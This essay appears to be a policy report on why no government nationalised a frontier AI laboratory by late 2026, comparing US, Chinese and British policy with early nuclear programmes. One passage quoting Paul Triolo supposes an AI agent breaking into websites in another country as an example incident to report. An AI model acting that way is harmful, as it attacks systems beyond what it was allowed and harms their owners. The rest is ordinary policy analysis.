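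The comparison with DuPont suggests why the government turned to threats. When DuPont left Hanford, the government kept the reactors, the patents and the plutonium, and needed only a new operator. If Anthropic stopped supplying new models, the Pentagon would keep copies of the old ones, which would soon fall behind competitors' models. A state that owns neither the plant nor the methods can change suppliers or put pressure on its current one, and the US government did both in early 2026.

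### Customer, but not founder

The United States partly met the marker for the state as founder and main customer, but only by being a customer. Federal agencies bought models under large agreements from all the leading American developers except Meta, and they relied on Claude enough that the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove it. But private investors and customers paid for the companies' growth, and the largest military awards were about 1% of one company's revenue. The Atomic Energy Commission's contractors, by contrast, worked in plants that would not have existed without public money.

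## Why did no government nationalise a frontier AI laboratory?

By early December 2026 no state had nationalised a frontier AI laboratory by taking ownership or full control of it. A secret takeover is unlikely, since investors and thousands of employees would have known about a new owner. But public ownership was no longer a fringe idea. The US government bought stakes in dozens of other companies, and both President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in favour of a public stake in AI.

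### From Intel to OpenAI

In August 2025 the US government bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded to the company. It took no seat on Intel's board. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals for shares, or for rights that could become shares, since Trump's second term began, at a total cost of about $30 billion. The Intel stake alone was later worth about $41 billion, which made further deals look attractive.

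OpenAI volunteered for partial public ownership. Altman first suggested a public stake to Trump in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). Under his proposal, AI companies would voluntarily hand over shares, and the returns would fund public purposes such as a dividend to every household. Trump told reporters on June 5, 2026, that he had spoken to all the companies and that the public could become their partner. By July, OpenAI was discussing a 5% government stake, according to *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI sought that autumn, the stake would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 for each American.

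No deal followed. Trump answered "I might" when asked in the autumn whether he would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had reportedly held no talks about a government stake. In October it promised 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", subject to its shareholders' approval (The National, *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash*, 2026). Anthropic would own the fund, so the government would get neither money nor votes.

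Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 18 would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), and companies such as Google would have to separate their AI business from the rest. A commission of seven, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions that it thought harmful. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay each American more than $1,000. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could stop a board from acting but could not outvote all the other shareholders, so the bill would give the government slightly less than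 full control.

Nationalisation also appeared in a bill in the US Congress, but only as an option to study. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require the Energy Department to test advanced models and draw up options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 used the same phrase, according to The Cairo Review. The compulsory parts of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill matter more because they would have come close to a licence. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join the testing programme and hand over weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026.

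Executives disagreed about how likely nationalisation was. On February 28, 2026, just after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, Altman said it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory" (Fox Business, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*). Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells software to the military, warned in a speech in early March that AI companies would provoke nationalisation if they took people's white-collar jobs and also refused to help the armed forces (Fortune, 2026). By June he was telling other company heads that "we're going to be nationalized" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Both of Karp's conditions were partly met that year, as Anthropic turned down two military uses and voters worried about jobs. The government punished that one supplier but did not take ownership of it.

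David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought the companies had frightened the public with talk of mass unemployment. He joked that he could almost support Sanders's bill as a "stupidity tax", but opposed government ownership because a state-run AI could watch citizens and reward approved behaviour.

### What was different in the 1940s?

The Army had paid for the nuclear plants, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 mostly moved them from military to civilian control, so the government created its nuclear monopoly without seizing a thriving industry. Taking over OpenAI or Google's AI business would intrude much more on private property than anything in that law.

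A good explanation of why no government took over a frontier AI laboratory also has to rest on something that was not true of nuclear technology, which did become a state monopoly in 1946.

| Explanation for no AI takeover | Did it also apply to nuclear technology in the 1940s? |
|---|---|
| Private investors paid for the work | No |
| The know-how is in the heads of mobile staff | Partly; scientists could leave, but no private reactor could hire them |
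| The Constitution protects owners | Yes, though courts had given presidents fewer warnings |
| Civilians use the technology widely | No |
| Americans dislike public ownership | Yes |
| Officials had cheaper ways to get what they wanted | Yes |
| There was no emergency | No in 1942; arguably yes in 1946 |

### Private money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which used figures that the Financial Times compiled after the first quarter. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the dollars of its day. Consumer prices have risen roughly eighteenfold since 1945:

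$2 billion × 18 = $36 billion

$725 billion ÷ $36 billion ≈ 20

Four companies planned to spend $725 billion in one year, about twenty times the inflation-adjusted cost of the whole Manhattan Project. That comparison overstates the relative size of AI spending, because the economy was much smaller in the 1940s. Berg and Ho's estimate of the project's peak spending, scaled to today's national income, is $122 billion a year, about a sixth of what the companies planned. Some of the $725 billion was also for ordinary cloud computing and, at Amazon, warehouses.

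Only the government would have paid for Hanford, which had no commercial customers. In 2026, however, the government could use frontier models without paying to develop them. After a takeover, taxpayers would have had to cover development as well as the purchase price. Buying OpenAI alone, at $1.4 trillion, would have cost almost forty times as much as the Manhattan Project.

Private investment explains why Washington did not need to found a laboratory, but it explains less well why Washington left the existing ones alone. A government that wanted to save time might have been tempted to take one over. The explanation also depends on investors staying enthusiastic, as they still were in November 2026, when Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public (Zvi, *AI #195*).

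### Staff who can leave

A former employee of a frontier laboratory, who writes as jhallard, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a government that seized a laboratory might lose its staff. Training a leading model has no fixed recipe, so the judgement of a few researchers can decide whether a company leads or trails. Many of these researchers are already rich and care about the company's mission. Meta hired leading researchers from its competitors with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but as of early 2026 it had still not caught up.

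jhallard then imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual, and a few senior safety researchers resign. Investors start to worry that officials could requisition the company's methods, so it struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered. The government guarantees the debts in return for board seats and more classified work, which slows research further. In the end it controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

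The scenario is a thought experiment, and no official is known to have given it as a reason for not nationalising a laboratory. It is also most plausible when the government takes over one laboratory and leaves its competitors free to hire the staff. If the US government took over all the laboratories, researchers would have to move abroad, change fields or work for the government.

The nuclear record supports that distinction. Many scientists left Los Alamos for universities after the war, and the weapons programme suffered for a time. But the state kept its monopoly, so a physicist who wanted to work on bombs or large reactors had to return to the government.

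### What the Constitution allows

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which courts normally set at market value. This makes a takeover expensive but does not forbid it. Sanders's bill labels the transfer a tax to avoid that cost. Shareholders would almost certainly sue, and judges would have to decide whether a tax that takes half of a company counts as a taking that requires compensation.

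A president would find it harder to nationalise a laboratory without Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he could not do this without authority from Congress, which had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which later courts have often followed, that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the action goes against its will.

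The Defense Production Act is a weak basis for taking a company from its shareholders. The 1950 act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The remaining powers cover orders and information.

Presidents had more freedom to seize companies before *Youngstown*. Roosevelt seized an aircraft factory in June 1941 to end a strike, six months before the United States entered the war. The ruling helps to explain why Trump did not take over a laboratory by executive order, but not why Congress did not pass a law to do so. The Fifth Amendment does not explain that either, since it was already in force when Congress created the nuclear monopoly.

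### Customers, ideology and cheaper tools

Wide civilian use seems to make a government takeover less likely, but mainly in peacetime. A clumsy takeover of ChatGPT or Claude would disrupt companies and hundreds of millions of users, whereas the state monopoly on atomic energy in 1946 inconvenienced almost nobody, because there were no nuclear power stations or customers. The US government did take over the railways in 1917 and the telephone network in 1918, when both were widely used, but it acted in wartime with Congress's authority and returned both within three years.

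American dislike of public ownership explains less than one might expect. It did not prevent the government's nuclear monopoly, and a Republican president who opposed AI regulation signed 43 equity deals in under two years. Ideology may still have affected the terms of those deals. The government accepted 9.9% of Intel without a board seat, which suggests that the administration was more comfortable investing in companies than managing them.

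The explanation that governments had less drastic tools than nationalisation is better supported. When officials wanted something specific from an AI company in 2026, they used a contract, an export letter or a threat. A government can even take charge of a private firm's main decisions without buying it, as the Dutch government did at the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. Informal influence goes even further. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI #196*, Trump intervened in November 2026 to have Nvidia's chief executive reinstated after a fall in the stock market.

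The US government also had less drastic tools than ownership in 1946. Congress could have allowed licensed private reactors then, as it did in 1954. It chose public ownership when the government already owned nearly all the nuclear plants, so keeping them was the easy option. AI companies were already privately owned, so the easy option was to leave them that way.

### An emergency that officials did not see

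The Cairo Review lists four conditions that could push Washington towards a takeover: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock from China. Mythos arguably met the first condition in the spring of 2026, according to the article. The third was partly met by then, given that the Pentagon needed months to remove Claude, but neither led to a takeover.

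The companies themselves gave officials reasons for alarm. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, and OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees at both companies thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. But Trump had called anxieties about AI a "hoax", as The National reported in October, and he regarded slower development as a gift to China.

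The most convincing explanation is that private money was available and the people with the power to order a takeover did not believe they faced an emergency. Their statements support this account of their beliefs. Saying only that there was no emergency can be circular, if people call a situation an emergency only once the government has acted. In 1942 the US government thought it was racing Germany for a weapon that no company would build, and in 1946 it kept what it had built. By 2026 it held no such belief about AI and had no comparable plants to keep.

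### Should the state own the laboratories?

The main arguments for public ownership start from different concerns. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders say the two companies may never make a lasting profit. They point out that a frontier model loses its value within months and that Chinese competitors give away models only slightly behind the best. Under their plan, if the companies collapsed, the government would turn their research operations into national laboratories and run their data centres like water or power utilities. Public owners could also stop the companies from repeating each other's training runs.

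Several readers of the essay objected that someone else would buy a failed company's assets, and that taxpayers should not rescue a business the market had rejected. The amount of money involved makes this a serious objection. The federal research budget that Schneier and Sanders cite covers all fields of science and is about $200 billion a year, less than a third of what four companies planned to invest in 2026. A public laboratory could spend much less if it stopped racing, but it would then probably fall behind private or Chinese developers that kept racing.

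Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants to nationalise the AI companies without waiting for a collapse. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few rich men should not control. After readers took this for a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies. The Fifth Amendment rules out seizure without compensation, and it is doubtful that the act could be used, because its requisition power has lapsed. His proposal is also in tension with his worry that AI is becoming part of the security state, since a seizure under a defence law would give that state control of it.

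According to The Business Times' *Who should own AI?*, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argue that states control nuclear technology because it has both peaceful and catastrophic uses, and that parts of the AI industry deserve the same treatment. They add that a few companies could turn economic power into political power, and that public research and everyone's data made the models possible. The newspaper replies that a state can restrict access to uranium but not to code already copied onto millions of laptops.

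That reply is right about models whose weights are public, but it is weaker against the proposal to nationalise only the leading laboratories, whose best weights stay on guarded servers. The Business Times concedes that the nuclear analogy "holds some water" in that case. Its better objection is that officials reward caution, so a state laboratory might be safer but also slower and less capable.

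Adam Thierer makes the broadest case against public ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that an economy discovers which ideas work through competition among many companies, and that a government with shares would start to pick winners. He objects to small stakes as well as full ownership, because both let officials steer a technology that affects speech and information. To share AI's wealth or reduce its risks, he prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

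The best answer to Thierer is that some people want public ownership because it would slow the race. Senator Sanders says the public "must have the ability to slow it down", and a loss of speed is a drawback only if speed is good. Thierer's warning about favouritism is harder to answer. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, supports small public stakes but admits that a state with shares in an AI company may become less willing to investigate it. He would put the shares in a separate fund with few or no voting rights. That would reduce the conflict of interest but also give up the control over safety that Ackerman, Baig and Annett want.

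### Is soft nationalisation a finding?

Cheng and Katzke forecast soft nationalisation, in which the state gains influence while companies stay private. The forecast appears to have succeeded, but it is broad. Kalash uses an even broader definition, writing that nationalisation "has already begun" and counting subsidies, procurement, export controls and security vetoes as part of it. By that definition, American aircraft makers and wheat farms would also count as nationalised, although they are privately owned.

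The Cairo Review's version of the forecast can be tested because it gives an order of stages, with compulsory reports first, then release conditions, then classified work. Events did not follow that order. The compulsory reports of 2024 ended in January 2025, and the Pentagon expanded its use of Claude in classified work that year. Officials blocked a release in June 2026 without having restored the reports. Federal control over developers appeared to be shrinking at the start of 2026 but growing six months later.

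Government influence over AI companies did increase during 2026. Calling this soft nationalisation adds a prediction that the influence will keep growing. That prediction will have been wrong if, by the end of 2028, the government has not gained any lasting power over a leading developer, such as compulsory testing before release, a voting stake or a right to direct its computing power. It would also be strong evidence against the prediction if a leading developer openly refused an important government request and suffered no penalty.

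### The ownership marker

The United States did not meet the marker for public ownership. The government's stake in Intel does not count, because Intel makes chips and is not a frontier developer. The Energy Department owned supercomputers, but none is known to have matched the largest private clusters. Abu Dhabi came formally closer when MGX, a state-backed investor based there, took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round. That stake gives Washington no control over Anthropic and is not known to have given Abu Dhabi any.

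A completed transfer of 5% of OpenAI to the US government would change the answer to "partly".

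## Did China treat AI as it treated the bomb?

Private money and constitutional limits helped keep American AI laboratories out of government control. Neither would have stopped the Chinese Communist Party from taking over AI developers. The party can force large private companies to restructure, and it once built nuclear weapons entirely inside the state. China therefore shows what a government did with frontier AI when it could have taken over the developers with few legal obstacles.

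### The ministry that built the bomb

On January 15, 1955, Mao Zedong and other party leaders met scientists in Beijing, looked at a sample of uranium ore and decided to start a nuclear weapons programme. American officials had threatened China with nuclear attack during the Korean War, and a new crisis over Taiwan was under way. In November 1956 the government created a ministry for the programme. From 1958 it was called the Second Ministry of Machine Building, a name that revealed nothing about its work. The Soviet Union had promised China a sample bomb but broke that promise in 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960.

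In November 1962 the party set up a Central Special Committee under Premier Zhou Enlai to push the programme towards a test. Its members included seven vice-premiers and seven ministers, so it could order factories, railways, universities and army units to supply whatever the programme lacked. China tested its first atomic bomb at Lop Nur, in the Xinjiang desert, on October 16, 1964. A hydrogen bomb followed in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. Chinese accounts call the effort "Two Bombs, One Satellite", and usually count the nuclear bomb and the guided missile as the two bombs.

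The main sites of China's bomb programme were in the remote north-west. They included a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a weapons laboratory on a plateau in Qinghai. Wang Ganchang, one of the programme's leading physicists, worked under a false name for 17 years.

By the end of 1956, the Communist Party had converted almost all private industry into state or joint state-private companies, so China did not need a law like the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to create a state monopoly on nuclear technology. The ministry ran the uranium mines, the plants and the laboratories. The state paid for everything, assigned scientists to their jobs and was the only customer.

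### Private developers under supervision

China's best-known AI developers all started as private businesses rather than as parts of a ministry. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, founded DeepSeek and financed it with his fund's money. Alibaba is an internet company listed in New York and Hong Kong, and Moonshot AI is a start-up funded by venture capital.

The state does own small parts of the industry. City governments' investment funds bought minority stakes in Z.ai, another leading developer, in 2025, and a state fund holds 1% "golden shares" in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance. China therefore partly met the marker for public ownership, which the United States did not meet at all.

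Public investment in AI was significant but smaller than private investment. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). A month later Alibaba alone promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than six times as much. Cities also issue vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing power, and Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for them in 2025. According to The Cairo Review, officials have also pushed large state-owned companies to build computing centres.

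China's rule on AI releases is stricter than any in American law. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and 90% must be acceptable. Much of the test is about politics, since the regulator's guidelines require models to "[a]dhere to socialist values" (The Diplomat, *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?*, 2024). By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

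This system partly meets the marker for a licence. It controls what a chatbot may tell the Chinese public, but a company can train a model of any size, or use one internally, without registering it.

The government's main plan for AI also promotes wide adoption, which the bomb programme never did. "AI Plus", which the State Council published in August 2025, aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

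### Giving the weights away

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, for anyone to download. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking for one kind of coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai the next day to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source".

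Open release is the opposite of weapons secrecy. Once others have copied the weights, the developer cannot recall them, refuse a customer or see what anyone does with the model. American soldiers, for example, could run Kimi K3 on their own machines. Developers can win foreign users by publishing weights. The Second Ministry had no comparable reason to publish a bomb design, because a bomb is worth less to its owner once rivals have it too.

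In *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* (March 2025), Yoon gave several reasons why an open model can become more valuable to its developer as more people use it. Outside programmers improve the models at no cost to the company, and free models make it harder for American competitors to charge for theirs. Foreign users also supply their own hardware, which helps companies that cannot buy enough advanced chips.

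The strategy also gave China influence abroad. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, billed as Japan's largest model and partly funded by the Japanese government, turned out to be built on DeepSeek's V3. Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen. On the day of the Kimi K3 release, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. The organization's purpose is to spread Chinese AI, so it does not count towards the marker for international control.

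Most Chinese developers publish their weights but keep their training data and training code private, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). By April 2026, Alibaba had also withheld its best model, apparently for business reasons. Like their American competitors, these companies kept trade secrets, but the state did not require them to keep their research secret.

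### Limits on people, deals and chips

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Singer and Sheehan give a reason to expect this to change. They argue that the party favours growth when it feels technologically behind and tightens control when it feels strong. After ChatGPT appeared, Beijing was flexible because Chinese companies had to catch up. DeepSeek's success restored its confidence, but the economy was weak. Technological confidence and the state of the economy had not pushed policy in opposite directions before in the years they studied. By 2026 there were several signs of tightening.

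Reported limits on foreign travel by AI specialists are the sign most reminiscent of the bomb programme, but also among the least certain. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The Straits Times' version of the story, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, notes that Beijing has long restricted nuclear scientists in this way, but that applying such limits to private companies is unusual. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and neither the companies nor the industry ministry commented. In September, Bloomberg's sources added that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

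The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes rules announced on September 15 that allow officials to bar people from leaving the country if they consider them a danger to its industrial or technological security. The rules do not show how many AI researchers the authorities have kept from leaving.

Beijing's treatment of Manus is better documented. The start-up, which made AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion in December 2025. Chinese officials reviewed the deal and made Meta undo it. The Financial Times reported that the officials also barred two founders from leaving China during the review. The case showed that a company founded in China could not escape Chinese control by moving its headquarters.

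Officials also discouraged companies from buying American chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration publicly summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in its H20. Trump later said that Beijing had broadly refused to let companies buy the better H200 because "they want to develop their own" (quoted in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*). Trump is not a neutral source, but Chinese chipmakers clearly benefited from the policy. They held 41% of the home market for AI processors by the spring of 2026, according to IDC figures in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Chinese leaders had learned a similar lesson about relying on a foreign supplier when they lost Soviet help in 1960.

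The evidence on military use is less clear. In October 2025 Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. This shows that the armed forces wanted the model, but not that the company worked for them, because anyone can install published weights without a contract. In 2024 Chinese military researchers adapted Meta's Llama, whose weights were also published, and Meta could not stop them.

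### The October export proposal

The most important change came on October 16, 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concerned AI. A developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a model that met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
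- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

The first threshold matches the one in Biden's abandoned rule on model weights. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by October 20 had reached it, and the largest had used about a fifth as much computing. Four models, including Kimi K3, exceeded the parameter limit. The third condition is the vaguest because ranking bodies disagree and a model could qualify on a single measure.

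A company's obligations would depend on how the model leaves the country. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) report the ministry's statement explaining this.

| How the model reaches foreigners | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| They use it through an app or an online connection | No licence |
| The developer publishes the weights | A licence, which could be automatic; no control over what is already public |
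| The developer runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | A licence, which could be automatic |
| A customer abroad installs a copy on its own servers | A licence |
| Any of the above, if the model learned from China's "core data" | Possibly banned |

In the first row, the Chinese ministry counted only a transfer of the technology itself as an export, whereas Lutnick's order of June 2026 treated a foreigner's use of Fable 5 as one.

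The second row shows how far the proposal is from nuclear secrecy, since a Chinese developer could free a technology from these controls by publishing it. But a new release would first need an automatic licence, and officials could one day stop granting it automatically. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing "isn't shutting off the outflow now, but is making clear that it can".

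The last row is closer to how governments treated nuclear technology. "Core data" is China's most sensitive legal category of data and covers matters such as national security. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), explains that a model's training data could bring the model under export control even if the data never left the country. The model would be restricted because of the data it learned from, much as Restricted Data is secret from its creation. But the rule would forbid exporting the model without making it secret inside China.

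The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the list as a proposal on December 3, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Only a duty to register exports of the listed technologies had taken effect. DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, registered and then went ahead with an open release and a foreign licensing deal within a week, according to a state broadcaster's account in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. China partly met the marker for controlled know-how, because registration was compulsory but licences were only proposed.

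Chinese AI companies began restricting their models before any licence was required. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot weakened their new models' ability to attack computer systems. Alibaba also released its latest Qwen flagship without the weights. These changes came amid a proposal to ban exports of certain AI tools for attacking critical systems, and the timing suggests that officials influenced them. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, had earlier reported that the commerce ministry was meeting developers to discuss limits on their best models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* calls that report suggestive but "not at all conclusive". The companies also had their own reasons, since hackers had been using DeepSeek's model in attacks and Alibaba had withheld weights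 before.

### Does Beijing need to own the companies?

An article in The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little reason to seize AI developers because it can already steer them. It can decide who gets public computing power and state contracts, demand security reviews, set standards and give informal instructions. Open seizure might drive away researchers and slow the companies down. Even in a crisis over Taiwan, or if an important company resisted instructions, officials would probably try tighter licensing and compulsory access first, according to the article.

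The treatment of Jack Ma's finance company, Ant Group, supports this view. In 2020 regulators stopped its share sale and forced it to restructure, and Ma largely disappeared from public life. The state got what it wanted without taking ownership of the company. The AI companies' quick response in 2026 to what was only a draft is consistent with the state having the same kind of power over them.

Critics reply that ownership is irrelevant because China's policy of civil-military fusion already makes private companies instruments of the state. The policy is meant to let the armed forces use civilian technology, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House allegation, made in a memo, that Alibaba was helping the Chinese military against American targets. Alibaba denied the allegation.

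The law is good evidence that the state could demand a company's help and that the company would find it hard to refuse, but weaker evidence that the state directs companies' research. The Cairo Review finds no sign that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the military industry, and notes that Anthropic, by contrast, placed engineers inside the NSA. Chinese military work is secret, so this lack of evidence means less than it would in the United States.

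The companies may also have acted in ways that state laboratories probably would not. According to InternetUA, Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. If they did, two of the country's leading AI developers were sending Chinese users' data to an American company. This is unproven, but a regulator would probably not need to investigate laboratories that the state already ran.

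Steering is therefore the better description of China's policy up to late 2026. Under this policy, Beijing had much more power over its AI developers than Washington had over its own, but less day-to-day control than Zhou Enlai's committee had over the bomb.

### Talks with Washington

China and the United States held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and had no way to check compliance. It also put no limit on frontier AI, because it concerned the command of weapons that both states already had.

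Trump and Xi went a little further in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Washington called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing called it the AI Dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording".

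The closest nuclear precedent for the channel is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Each government controlled its own arsenal and could expect its own officers to report an accident, but an AI incident would probably begin inside a company. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which ones to pass on. He gave the example of an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that he doubts relations could support much more than the September summit produced.

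Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the two countries had begun this work, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (November 11, 2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He reportedly expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The next round was due in November, but no result appears to have become public by early December.

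## Did the allies of the United States follow the same course?

Most American allies had no leading AI developer to take over or steer. They relied on models and chips from American companies, much as Britain relied on the United States for work on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. When Congress ended that cooperation in 1946, Britain built its own bomb.

### The partner that Congress shut out

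In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kg of uranium-235. Their memorandum led to a British bomb project, whose findings helped persuade the United States to start its own.

On August 19, 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt signed the secret Quebec Agreement, which pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. The two countries agreed not to use the bomb against each other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to a third country. Churchill also gave the United States a veto over Britain's commercial uses of nuclear energy after the war.

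Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime agreement with Britain when they voted in 1946 to ban the sharing of nuclear information. Prime Minister Clement Attlee and a handful of ministers decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In July 1958 the United States agreed to share weapons information with Britain again. The Soviet launch of Sputnik had made the United States more willing to cooperate, but Britain had also shown that it could build the weapons alone.

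### Cut off for weeks, not years

A US order in June 2026 barred foreigners, including those from allied countries, from two Anthropic models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said that such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

In September the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, lost access as well, because Anthropic offered its new Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said this was the policy "with every new frontier model". The institute had still tested OpenAI's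 GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the policy may have allowed British tests after the American review. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that by October 12 the institute was again testing new American models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

British officials took their dependence on foreign AI seriously. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, had already ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access to the newest models, according to a Financial Times report cited in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. AI minister Kanishka Narayan called reliance on foreign technology a question of national security and "democratic power", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

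Britain did not start a national project to build a frontier model. Smith (2026) notes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the country has no general-purpose AI developer of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google has owned it since 2014. The government's Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, began in 2025 with up to £500 million. The four big American technology companies planned to invest roughly a thousand times as much in 2026 alone.

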